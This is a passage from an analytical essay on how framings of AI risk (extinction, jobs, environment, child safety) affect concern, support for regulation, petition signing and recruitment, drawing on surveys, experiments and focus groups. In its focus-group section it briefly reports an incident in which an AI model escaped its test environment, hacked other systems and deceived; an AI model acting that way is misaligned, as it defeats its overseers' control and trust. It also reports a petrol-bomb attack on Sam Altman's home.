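The founder also reported that anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. Unless the Lab assigned people to be angry, this is a correlation. People who are already politically active may get angry about AI more easily and also sign more petitions. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign* describes a study in which expressions of outrage led people to share petitions more, and petitions that were shared more had more signatures.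 Apart from this effect, however, outrage was associated with fewer signatures. An angry message might therefore spread widely on social media but make its readers less likely to sign. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the first is about anger in readers and the second is about anger in messages.

The founder cited low turnout at a London march as support for the ranking. But *One year of PauseAI UK* notes that a group focused on existing harms helped to organise the march, which makes it a poor test of extinction messaging.

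### Two rankings with different lists

In both the American and British studies, messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction, which came last. The studies used different methods in different countries, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. A campaign that has room for one short message and wants the general public to find it compelling therefore has a reason to try a different message before extinction.

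The studies do not agree, however, on what should come first. Environmental harm won the British trial but was not among the six American themes. A ranking includes only what researchers thought to ask about, and they can easily miss a subject that is just becoming prominent. Clearer Thinking, which studied 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, noted that it had left out environmental damage, the effects of data centres on nearby communities and the possible collapse of an AI investment bubble. All three had become more prominent while the experiment was running.

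Other evidence makes the success of environmental messages plausible. In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, information about AI's environmental harms reduced support for subsidising the adoption of AI-enabled technology, and it made little difference whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist. But the experiment did not compare the environment with jobs or extinction, so it cannot confirm the British ranking.

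Rankings also change with the news. Anger about child safety surged in the British participants' written answers in the week when the scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. The American fieldwork took place days before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack. Trippenbach and colleagues thought that worries about global security had already raised the scores for weapons of mass destruction. A campaign that relies on either ranking a year later should repeat the test.

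### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offered three psychological explanations for why extinction messages were weak. They acknowledged that they had inferred these from research on other subjects and had no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI. The rankings do not provide that evidence, because different causes could have put extinction messages last. But the explanations lead to different predictions, and some of the study's other results are relevant to them.

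People's reluctance to think about death may be one explanation, but it is probably not the main one. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people anxious, and they protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or clinging to what they already believe. If this were the main problem, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly, but they did better than messages about inequality. The researchers' best example of a subject that captured public attention, news that teenagers had killed themselves after forming attachments to chatbots, was also about death.

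People who attended the Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did not react defensively either. Kestin and Soares reported that the median estimate of the danger rose from 50% to 70%. But people who avoid thoughts of death probably would not have attended.

The matched messages described earlier would give a better test. If thoughts of death are the problem, the message about ten million deaths should do much worse than the one about ten million lost jobs, and raising the toll from ten million to everyone should make little further difference. If people respond well to the message about ten million deaths and badly only to the one about extinction, something other than thoughts of death must be responsible.

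The next explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI ability doubles every six months. After five years it will have grown about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024), but someone who expects the first six months' gain to repeat each time will predict only elevenfold growth. A warning that superintelligence could arrive within a few years may sound absurd to that person.

This could explain why people reject detailed forecasts of rapid progress, but a one-sentence message about extinction doesn't need to mention the speed of progress. People who underestimate progress should also underestimate how soon AI could take their jobs, yet the message about jobs ranked first. A tester could check the explanation by asking respondents to solve a simple problem about doubling. If the explanation is right, people who solve the problem should rank extinction higher than people who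 don't, even after controlling for education.

The remaining explanation is that people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Few people can connect an AI takeover with anything they have experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues used this to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though it was also about the end of civilisation. Viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered bombed cities.

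This explanation fits the success of messages about jobs better than the other two do. But people without children ranked the children theme second, so a message does not have to be about the reader's own life. It may be enough that readers can picture a victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in which stories about AI harms raised concern more when they had identifiable victims, apparently because those stories were more vivid. The stories were drafted with ChatGPT and edited to match in length and tone. If vividness is what matters, a well-told story about one family could help an extinction message considerably. However, the therapist message was also a personal story, and it was the one that weakened its theme's results.

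The founder's summary replaces this explanation with another, that extinction leaves no hero to cheer for and nobody to rescue, and attributes it to Trippenbach and colleagues. Their paper does not make that argument. The hypothesis is reasonable, and a tester could examine it by adding a sentence about people working to prevent the disaster.

### Disbelief and weak signs of failure

A simpler possibility is that many people think extinction is unlikely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated existential risks as considerably less likely than immediate ones. Trippenbach and colleagues cited similar surveys as confirmation that psychological barriers were at work. But someone who has considered the argument and puts the chance of extinction at 1% may have no bias to overcome and may just want evidence.

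If readers reject the extinction message because they avoid thoughts of death, a campaign should change the subject or soften the tone. If they don't believe the claim, it should explain the claim better or find a messenger they trust. To tell which is happening, a tester could ask people how likely they think mass unemployment and extinction are. If those who consider the two equally likely still find the extinction message much less compelling, disbelief cannot be the whole explanation.

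Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google searches to argue that extinction warnings had failed to engage the public. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed low overall. Searches for "AI suicide" surged in August 2025 after news of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose around the same time. The researchers described this evidence as illustrative, and it is hard to draw firmer conclusions from it. People search for the details of a news story, whereas a general warning gives them less to look up. Google also scales its charts to the highest point, so one large spike makes everything else look flat.

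Polls do not clearly show a failure either. The founder, citing the Seismic Foundation, wrote that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cited the Foundation's 2025 survey and a British government survey as evidence that concern had held steady at around 60%. The figures may come from differently worded questions. Until someone compares answers to the same question, neither claim is good evidence of how extinction messages have affected public opinion.

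## Whether the framing changes support for regulation

Campaigners on AI risk usually want new laws, so testers often measure whether a message increases support for regulation. Support is hard to increase because most people already favor regulation. The results are also easy to misread because support depends heavily on how the question is worded.

### Wide support and little worry

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. After adjusting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 70% of Americans would say yes and 21% no. Yet 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years.

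Even if all of the 28% who worried at least a fair amount wanted a regulator, another 42% of the population, and therefore most supporters, must have wanted one without worrying much. People who expected more good than harm from AI were more likely to oppose a regulator. Worry and belief in extinction tended to go with support, but these links were not robust.

By contrast, about 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it. People who worried more or thought extinction more likely were more inclined to support a pause.

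Rethink Priorities then polled Americans on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, which ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Few people in the April poll had thought extinction likely, so many of those who agreed probably considered it a small risk that was still worth reducing.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey in which a new sample explained why they agreed or disagreed with the statement. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. Some gave more than one reason. Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to name other priorities (43.3% compared with 27.8%).

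These are percentages of the 31.2% who disagreed, so only about 7% of the whole sample disagreed and said that AI would not cause extinction (0.312 × 0.234). More people may have doubted the risk without saying so. But many comments objected only to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, and someone who rejects that comparison can still want strict rules for AI. A tester could measure how much the comparison lowers agreement by showing half the sample a version of the statement that ends after "global priority".

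### What has changed since 2023

Americans have become more worried about AI. Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey of about 5,600 adults found that the share who worried only a little or not at all had fallen to 56% by early 2025. Nearly all of the drop had happened by the summer of 2024.

In a small test of framing, the Pulse survey also asked about 2,800 people to rate their agreement with statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. Half of these people also saw a statement of concern about problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations, and their agreement averaged 1.4. The other half saw a version that put those problems ahead of more speculative harms, and their agreement averaged 1.0. Critics of extinction talk may therefore win more agreement by describing present harms than by ranking them above speculative ones. People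 who agreed that AI was dangerous also tended to agree with whichever version they saw.

By autumn 2026, polls found majorities for regulation whatever the question wording, but the size of the majority varied. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reported that 76% of 2,980 Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 73% of daily AI users. In the same month, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share who wanted more regulation at 66%. In Rutgers' survey of 5,154 adults, described in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, majorities of both Democrats (62%) and Republicans (57%) wanted AI strictly regulated.

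Differences between such figures may not show a trend. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, which is the closest match to the 70% who wanted a federal regulator in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll. But Monmouth University had asked almost the same question three months before Rethink Priorities, in January 2023, and found only 55% in favour. Since these two similar polls differed by 15 points within three months, a rise of four points over three years may mean nothing.

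It is safer to compare answers to the same question over time. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the yearly share of people who feel more concerned than excited about AI. That share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Over the same years, the share who name AI as a likely cause of extinction has risen severalfold. So the majority who are mainly concerned about AI has not kept growing as awareness of extinction risk has spread.

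Majorities also express doubts about AI when questions don't mention regulation. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, described a probability-based poll of 2,140 adults. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, and eight in ten thought the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. This support for human control doesn't show that people fear extinction, since they might want humans to control hiring decisions or weapons.

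### How a ceiling hides the better message

When most people already support a policy, even a very persuasive message can add little support, which researchers call a ceiling effect. In the invented example below, an extinction message persuades 20% of the people who did not already support a policy, a near-term-harm message persuades 30% of them, and neither message loses any existing supporters.

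| | Regulation in general | A demanding policy |
|---|---|---|
| Support without a message | 76% | 30% |
| Support after the extinction message | 80.8% | 44% |
| Support after the near-term-harm message | 83.2% | 51% |
| Gap between the messages | 2.4 points | 7 points |
| Readers per message needed for 80% power | About 4,000 | About 800 |

The near-term-harm message is 1.5 times as persuasive as the extinction message in both columns. But a tester who asked only about regulation in general, with 700 readers per message, would find no significant difference about four times in five. The tester might then report that the framing makes no difference, when support was already too high for the question to show one reliably. Conversely, citing the 81% of readers who supported regulation after an extinction message would overstate the message's effect, because 76% would have supported it anyway.

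Actual gains may be even smaller, because some people who don't yet support regulation oppose it on principle. A seven-point scale leaves a little more room for gains, since a supporter can still move from 5 to 7.

A German survey shows that measured support for AI regulation depends heavily on the question asked. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people. They estimated that 90% wanted legal requirements for AI, including 73% of those who thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict.

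Fear that AI will become uncontrollable was only weakly related to support for legal requirements. In the paper's model, this fear influences support mainly through people's views of the EU rules. Combining the published percentages on that basis gives estimated support of about 91% among people who strongly shared the fear and 88% among those who strongly rejected it. The gap was much larger when people were asked whether the EU rules were strict enough, with 48% of those who strongly shared the fear saying they were not, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected it. These are correlations, and people may fear losing control of AI because they think the rules are weak. Even so, a tester who asked only about legal requirements would have concluded that fear was almost irrelevant.

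### Messages that have moved support

When support is already high, a message has less room to raise it, but can still change it. In the petition experiment mentioned earlier, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), some participants read a fictitious statement by a politician about automation and AI. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement about jobs and working conditions raised that by 6.7 percentage points, or about a fifth of the remaining 36%. A balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

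The pessimistic statement moved support for regulation more than the optimistic one did, even though support, at 64%, had more room to fall than to rise. However, Brodeur and colleagues found that good news about AI and the environment can shift opinion against regulation.

The 6.7-point difference may be unreliable, since the control group had about 20% more people than each of the others, perhaps because some participants quit at a compulsory quiz about the statement they had read. The difference between the pessimistic and optimistic statements was 9.3 points, and this comparison avoids most of the problem because readers of both faced a quiz.

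Wanting politicians to intervene did not correspond closely to support for particular measures. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education policies. Perhaps reading any statement about AI made people feel that something should be done. Support for taxing robots differed more clearly between the statements, and was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

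For catastrophic risk, the best evidence comes from Johanna's Oxford experiment, which reused Rethink Priorities' question about a federal regulator. Participants who read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article all showed more support than the control group. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they found it more credible and left it thinking that regulation would work, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.23 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller effect of tone.

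The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. This fits the 2023 poll, in which worry and belief in extinction predicted support for a pause better than they predicted support for a regulator, and the German survey, in which fear predicted demand for stricter rules. Beliefs about the danger seem to matter more when the policy is more restrictive.

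Because a pause starts with less support, any good message may have more room to raise it. Another possible explanation is that people think only a severe danger justifies such a drastic step. A survey could test these explanations by showing some people a message about job losses and others a message about extinction. If lower starting support is the whole explanation, both messages should raise support for a pause more than support for a regulator, but only the extinction message should do so if people need a severe danger to justify a pause.

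*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of regulation, which appears to conflict with the 2023 poll. But the study surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, compared with the poll's 2,444, so it could detect a weaker link. It also used a seven-point scale instead of a yes-or-no question and asked about risk in general.

None of these experiments compares how extinction and near-term-harm messages affect support for regulation, and Hoes and Gilardi's main published results do not cover that outcome.

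### Agreement, priority and cost

AI's salience, meaning how high it ranks among the problems people consider important, is much lower than support for regulating it. In December 2025, only 7% of the Americans surveyed by Navigator Research put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That figure rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The figure for inflation and the cost of living was 61%.

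Over the same ten months, Americans' support for more regulation rose by only six points, to 66%, while salience tripled, partly because it started so low. Politicians have reason to watch both numbers, because many of the people they would disappoint by ignoring AI care more about something else.

A framing could be valuable without changing anyone's opinion of regulation if it made existing supporters care more about the issue. To test this, researchers could ask people about their priorities a week after they see the message, in a survey that does not otherwise mention AI. Asking straight afterwards would partly measure whether people remember the message.

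Support also depends on what people must give up, or think they must. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The choice of alternative made an even larger difference:

| Policy | Alternative offered | Chose the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
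| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% |

Voters can produce these results without changing their minds. A voter who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, will choose the ban in the first row and reject it in the second. A campaign could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer a ban to no regulation, but saying that 63% want a ban would be misleading. Because voters' choices depend on the alternatives offered, testers who compare framings must offer every group the same ones.

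Agreement in the survey was highest for statements that named no alternative. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. The second statement combines two claims, so respondents who accepted only one had no good way to answer.

Support for regulation is more informative when the question names a drawback, although survey respondents don't have to live with the drawbacks they accept. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that American voters still preferred rules when told that the country might lose its lead in AI. Forced choices between policies can help too. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people rated even the less popular kinds of regulation above the midpoint, but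 when they had to choose between two proposals, those that put safety before innovation had a 12-point advantage.

Specific policies aren't always less popular than the general idea. For conservatives in the next study, they were easier to accept.

### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

In July and August 2026, Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a message to show how they feel about each part. The scripts were meant to argue for safety rules on the basis of catastrophic risk.

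The first round found that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
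- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

This matches the 2023 polls, in which most people wanted a regulator but few worried much. It also suggests that a campaign for these policies may not need to convince people about extinction. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" as a concept because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

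The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, to argue that catastrophe was plausible. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Distrust of technology companies can't easily explain the difference. In the poll described by Millman, 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, but Republicans were slightly less distrustful than others.

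Conservatives might have been more receptive to a different messenger. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that voters agreed more with a statement about AI from Pope Leo XIV than with statements from a Republican senator and several technology figures. But the statements also differed in content, and it is easier to agree that builders of AI should cultivate moral discernment than that AI undermines America. To isolate the messenger's effect, researchers would have to attribute the same warning to different people.

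For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings in its script with an account of an incident in which an AI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Details of the incident had emerged between the rounds. Engagious reported that the new script had a sizeable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and risks that had seemed like conjecture in the first round now seemed real.

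The story could plausibly explain the change, but the scripts also differed in other ways. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have pre-empted that objection from sceptics. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had received poorly, and instead said that AI is dehumanising, which they received much better. Those who liked that passage may have been more receptive to the rest. The second-round participants were either new, and perhaps easier to persuade, or the same people, who had already heard a similar script.

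Focus groups also involve few people, who hear one another's reactions. These groups can show why an argument fails, as the objections to the first script did, but researchers cannot use them to estimate how many voters a message would win over.

### Testing whether present problems should come first

Engagious recommends a narrative that starts with present problems and turns to catastrophe later, on the idea that speakers earn credibility by talking about what the audience already worries about. But Engagious had adopted this approach before the research began, and it reported no comparison with a script that opened with catastrophe. The tests suggest that this order can work, but they don't show that it works better than another.

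An experiment could vary the order while keeping the paragraphs the same:

| Version | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Present first | Present problems | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe first | Catastrophe | Present problems |
| Present only | Present problems | Unrelated text |
| Catastrophe only | Catastrophe | Unrelated text |
| Control | Unrelated text | Unrelated text |

Every version except the control would end with the same list of policies. In the three versions that mention catastrophe, half the readers would be given the real incident as evidence and the other half would be given the executives' warnings, in passages of equal length. This makes eight groups in total. Several writers should each write their own set of paragraphs.

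With 350 people in each group, or 2,800 in all, the comparison between the two orders would involve 700 people on each side and could reliably detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. Testing whether the incident helps more when present problems come first requires comparing two differences, so the same sample could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

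The outcomes should include how plausible readers find a catastrophe, whether they support a federal regulator, and whether they support a more demanding policy such as a pause. Readers should also have the chance to sign a real petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested 15 kinds of persuasive conversation with AI, and the ones that most increased support for a petition were not reliably the ones that led the most people to sign it. Researchers who measured only support could therefore choose the wrong script for getting signatures.

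Engagious's sequence would be supported if "Present first" beat "Catastrophe first". The comparison between "Present first" and "Present only" matters just as much to a campaign. If those two did equally well on the six policies, the warnings of catastrophe would add no support, and a campaign for those policies could omit them. A campaign for a pause would need to see the results for a pause before omitting the warnings.

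## Whether survey results predict recruitment and lasting persuasion

A campaign needs people who will work for its policies as well as people who agree with them. Someone who joins has usually liked what they read, decided to act, signed up, and then attended a protest or changed careers, and the campaign also needs them to stay. Most framing studies measure only the beginning of this process.

| Step | Evidence that reaches it |
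|---|---|
| Liking a message or finding it compelling | Rethink Priorities' pilots, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* |
| Saying one is interested or willing to act | A question about learning more in the British pilot, Social Change Lab's index |
| A small real act, such as a signature or donation | Petition experiments, the longtermist donation experiments |
| Attending a protest or changing careers | Protest turnout, without random assignment |
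| Staying involved | Surveys of current members, without random assignment |

None of these studies randomly assigned people to framings of AI risk and then counted who was still involved a year later. Differences in attendance and retention can reverse a ranking based on initial popularity. Suppose 10,000 people see each of two adverts. The more popular one brings in 300 sign-ups, of whom 10% attend a meeting, and 20% of those attendees are still active a year later, leaving six people. The other brings in 200 sign-ups, but 20% attend and 30% of those stay, leaving 12.

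Social Change Lab wrote in its funding proposal on Manifund that the project could fail if messages worked in an experiment but not in a real campaign.

### Changing minds and getting supporters to act

The best evidence that persuasion does not always predict recruitment is from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI chatbots tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. Compared with a non-political chat, the persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

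Conversations packed with facts about the issue were among the best at increasing support for a petition. But they raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies, compared with 23.7 points for conversations that could draw on every strategy. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

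The researchers also found no correlation between a conversation's effect on support and its effect on signing, but a moderate correlation is still possible. In the first experiment the correlation was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.55, and chance errors in the individual estimates would have pushed it towards zero.

The finding about existing supporters matters more for AI, because most people already favour regulation. A message could leave average support unchanged and still bring in many volunteers from that majority. But the participants were paid to talk to a chatbot, and signing a petition takes a minute, so the results may not carry over to volunteering for a day, let alone changing careers.

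### Why average liking can mislead

Few people ever join a campaign, so recruitment depends on those who respond most strongly. Suppose enthusiasm follows a normal distribution and people join only if they score above 7. (This is an underlying scale with no upper limit, unlike a seven-point survey question.) Framing A has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while framing B has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. For A, the joining point is

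(7 − 5.0)/0.8 = 2.5

standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.6% of people pass it. For B, it is

(7 − 4.5)/1.2 ≈ 2.1

standard deviations above the mean, and about 1.9% pass it. B is less popular but recruits three times as many people.

The better framing also depends on how much the campaign is asking for:

| Score needed to act | Framing A | Framing B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (sign a petition) | 27% | 20% |
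| 6 (attend a meeting) | 11% | 11% |
| 7 (join) | 0.6% | 1.9% |

Message A would do better here in a petition test, but message B would do better in a membership drive. Researchers may therefore pick the wrong message for finding organisers even if they record real signatures.

Averages still matter. If A's mean rose from 5.0 to 5.2 with the same spread, the share who joined would double to 1.2%. B's lower average does not help it recruit. It draws more people than A only because reactions to it vary more, and a tester has to measure that variation rather than assume it.

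Recruitment is difficult to measure. On a seven-point scale, a future organiser and a mild well-wisher may both choose 7. In the example, 700 readers per framing would produce about four recruits for A and 13 for B. Reliably detecting that difference would require about 1,250 readers per framing, whereas detecting the difference in averages would require only about 65. Testers should at least report how many people chose the top of the scale. David Moss of Rethink Priorities made a similar suggestion to a reader who asked how to interpret the averages.

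MaxDiff scores can hide enthusiasm too. A message that people pick as the best 25% of the time and the worst 45% of the time scores −0.20, the same as one they pick as the best 5% of the time and the worst 25%. A recruiter would probably prefer the first message. For the extinction messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the number of "best" choices would be more useful to a recruiter than the average score.

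Longtermism's low average could conceal a small but enthusiastic following. The American pilot gives little sign of one, since fewer people chose longtermism as their favourite than chose any other item. But if the following were one person in 500, each group would include only one or two of them, too few to notice.

Such people may also be easier to find at universities. In experiments by Schubert and colleagues, Oxford students were more likely than British adults in general to judge extinction uniquely bad. A large student survey from May 2022 was titled *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet*. If most sympathetic students haven't heard of EA, reaching them may matter more than refining the wording.

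The people who respond most strongly may also include someone a campaign would not want, and an average rating would not reveal such a rare response. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol-bomb attack on Sam Altman's home. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the suspect had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack. One case cannot show that extinction messages cause violence, and Transformer pointed out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if such warnings caused it.

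### Who joins, and who stays

In the thread under *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill warned that people recruited by fear of extinction might drift away if AI progress slowed, or even try to speed it up.

One writer disagreed in a reply, arguing that asking people to accept longtermism first can only make recruitment harder, because anyone who works on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway. The writer knew of very few people who accepted those arguments but chose other work because they did not care about future generations. The writer saw a bigger danger that people who already found the risk convincing would hear about 10³⁰ future people and decide that the field was not for them. But the writer conceded that longtermism might lead some people to AI risk indirectly, because those who join effective altruism for its sake then meet others who talk about AI.

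Surveys of the effective altruism community offer some evidence. Of about 3,000 people surveyed in 2022 for Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey*, 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future are "the most important consideration when it comes to doing good", and 37% disagreed. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, about 70% of some 1,850 respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority. Average agreement with the statement about the long-term future had fallen by only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

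If about 46% still agreed in 2024, then at least 24% of respondents (70 − 46), or about a third of those who prioritised AI, gave it high priority without endorsing the statement. A movement that required members to agree would have excluded them, which supports the reply to MacAskill. However, the statement is close to strong longtermism, and many of these people may accept the weak version that MacAskill preferred to promote.

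The average can also mislead because answers clustered at agreement and disagreement, with fewer people in between. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covers people who spend more than five hours a week on a cause, prompted a dispute about whether effective altruists are "lukewarm" about longtermism. A community's average can be lukewarm even if few of its members are.

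MacAskill's side can cite the views of the most committed members. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, and 13% only to a near-term one. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% and 31%. Perhaps longtermists are more likely to stay. But people may also become longtermists after joining, or leave because they disagree with the community's priorities. Elsey and Moss also classed AI risk and biosecurity as longtermist causes, so some respondents counted as longtermists may mainly fear for their own lives.

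A reader of the 2024 results raised the same objection, noting that many people expect danger from AI within ten years. The reply was that people who prioritised AI also wanted to give almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist work. But the survey labelled that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone worried only about the next decade could have chosen it.

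Respondents to a smaller survey in the winter of 2023–24 answered the question closest to MacAskill's fear, which was whether they would have joined effective altruism if it had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57% thought they would at least probably have joined, and 32% thought it more likely that they would not have. Most also said that the movement's ideas had attracted them more than its specific causes.

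A substantial minority of respondents seem to have joined the movement for a particular cause, and they might leave if its priorities changed. But the survey could not count people who had already left, and respondents had to guess what they would have done in different circumstances. The survey also mentioned the ideas of effective altruism in general, not longtermism in particular.

AI progress has not slowed since 2022, so the conditions under which MacAskill expected people to drift away have not arisen. A survey of current members also cannot show whether former members have gone on to speed up AI. To find out, researchers would have to record why people joined and keep in touch with those who left.

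### Sign-ups and turnout in 2025 and 2026

*One year of PauseAI UK* presents a theory of recruitment in which wording matters less than timing. It describes the public as a bell curve, in which people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about superhuman AI. As AI improves, the cutoff for worry moves closer to the average and more people pass it. If the cutoff is now 2.5 standard deviations above the average, 0.6% of people have passed it. Moving it to 2.0 would raise the share to 2.3%, and moving it to 1.5 would raise it to 6.7%. PauseAI UK therefore tries to be easy to find when people become worried and to give them something to do, and does not see persuading the wider public as its main task.

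PauseAI UK also argues that its focus on future AI lets it grow faster than groups concerned with existing harms. Its largest protest does not support this. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, and half of them came with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on existing harms, which matched the turnout of the more established PauseAI UK. But the two groups had different organisers and contacts, so the turnout was not a fair test of their messages either.

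The shared march also complicates the claim that attendance doubles about every seven months. A commenter pointed out that only about 150 of the 300 marchers had come with PauseAI, up from roughly 20 people about two and a half years earlier. On those rough figures, attendance doubled about every ten months, or about every eight months if all 300 marchers are counted.

The commenter's figures also provide rare evidence of how many people follow through. PauseAI's sign-up page for the march had 227 registrations, and about two-thirds that number came. For a protest in June 2025, more than 100 people signed up and about 75 came. These figures are for people who had already registered, and the proportion who attend would probably be much lower among people who only tell a pollster that they would protest.

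The technology founder who summarised Social Change Lab's trial contrasted the march's turnout with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. But marching takes far more time than signing a petition, and the march was about a worldwide danger while the petition was about a local building. Transformer reported that a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Without a similar protest about jobs in the same city, it is hard to tell how much the message affected turnout.

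Growth in membership is just as hard to attribute to wording. Li, McCurdy and colleagues reported in *CEA is growing again* that 25% more people took part in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025. That spring, Rethink Priorities wrote on Manifund that its tests had influenced changes to the Centre's main introductory page. The new wording may have helped, but so may spending, publicity or rising interest in AI. The Centre already sorts people into tiers, from exploring effective altruism to committing to it. If it randomly assigned newcomers to different versions of the introductory page and recorded which one each saw, it could compare how many people from each group reached the higher tiers.

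Climate campaigners have come closer to a proper field test. For *Tell don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters worked with Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial of adverts for local events, which reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The trial compared urgent instructions with polite invitations and also varied the pictures (LSE, *New insights on how climate movements can use social media*, 2026). An AI campaign could run the same kind of trial with extinction and near-term-harm adverts.

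An advert test that counted recruits instead of clicks would need a very large audience. If one advert recruited 10 people in every 10,000 and another recruited 12, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 430,000 people per advert. If the better advert recruited 20 in every 10,000, about 24,000 people per advert would be enough.

### How long an effect lasts

Testers usually measure opinions within minutes of showing a message, but a campaign needs people to still support it when a bill comes to a vote. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that reading one news article had a small effect, and that such effects might add up over many articles or might each fade before they could. The study measured people after a single article, so it could not show which happens.

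Whether a survey result predicts lasting persuasion depends on how quickly the message's effect fades. Suppose a message raises support by 5 points and half the effect disappears every two weeks. After eight weeks, about 0.3 points remain. If people see a new message every week and the effects add up, support will eventually be about 17 points above its starting level just after each message. But if half the effect disappears every day, weekly messages will never raise support by much more than 5 points.

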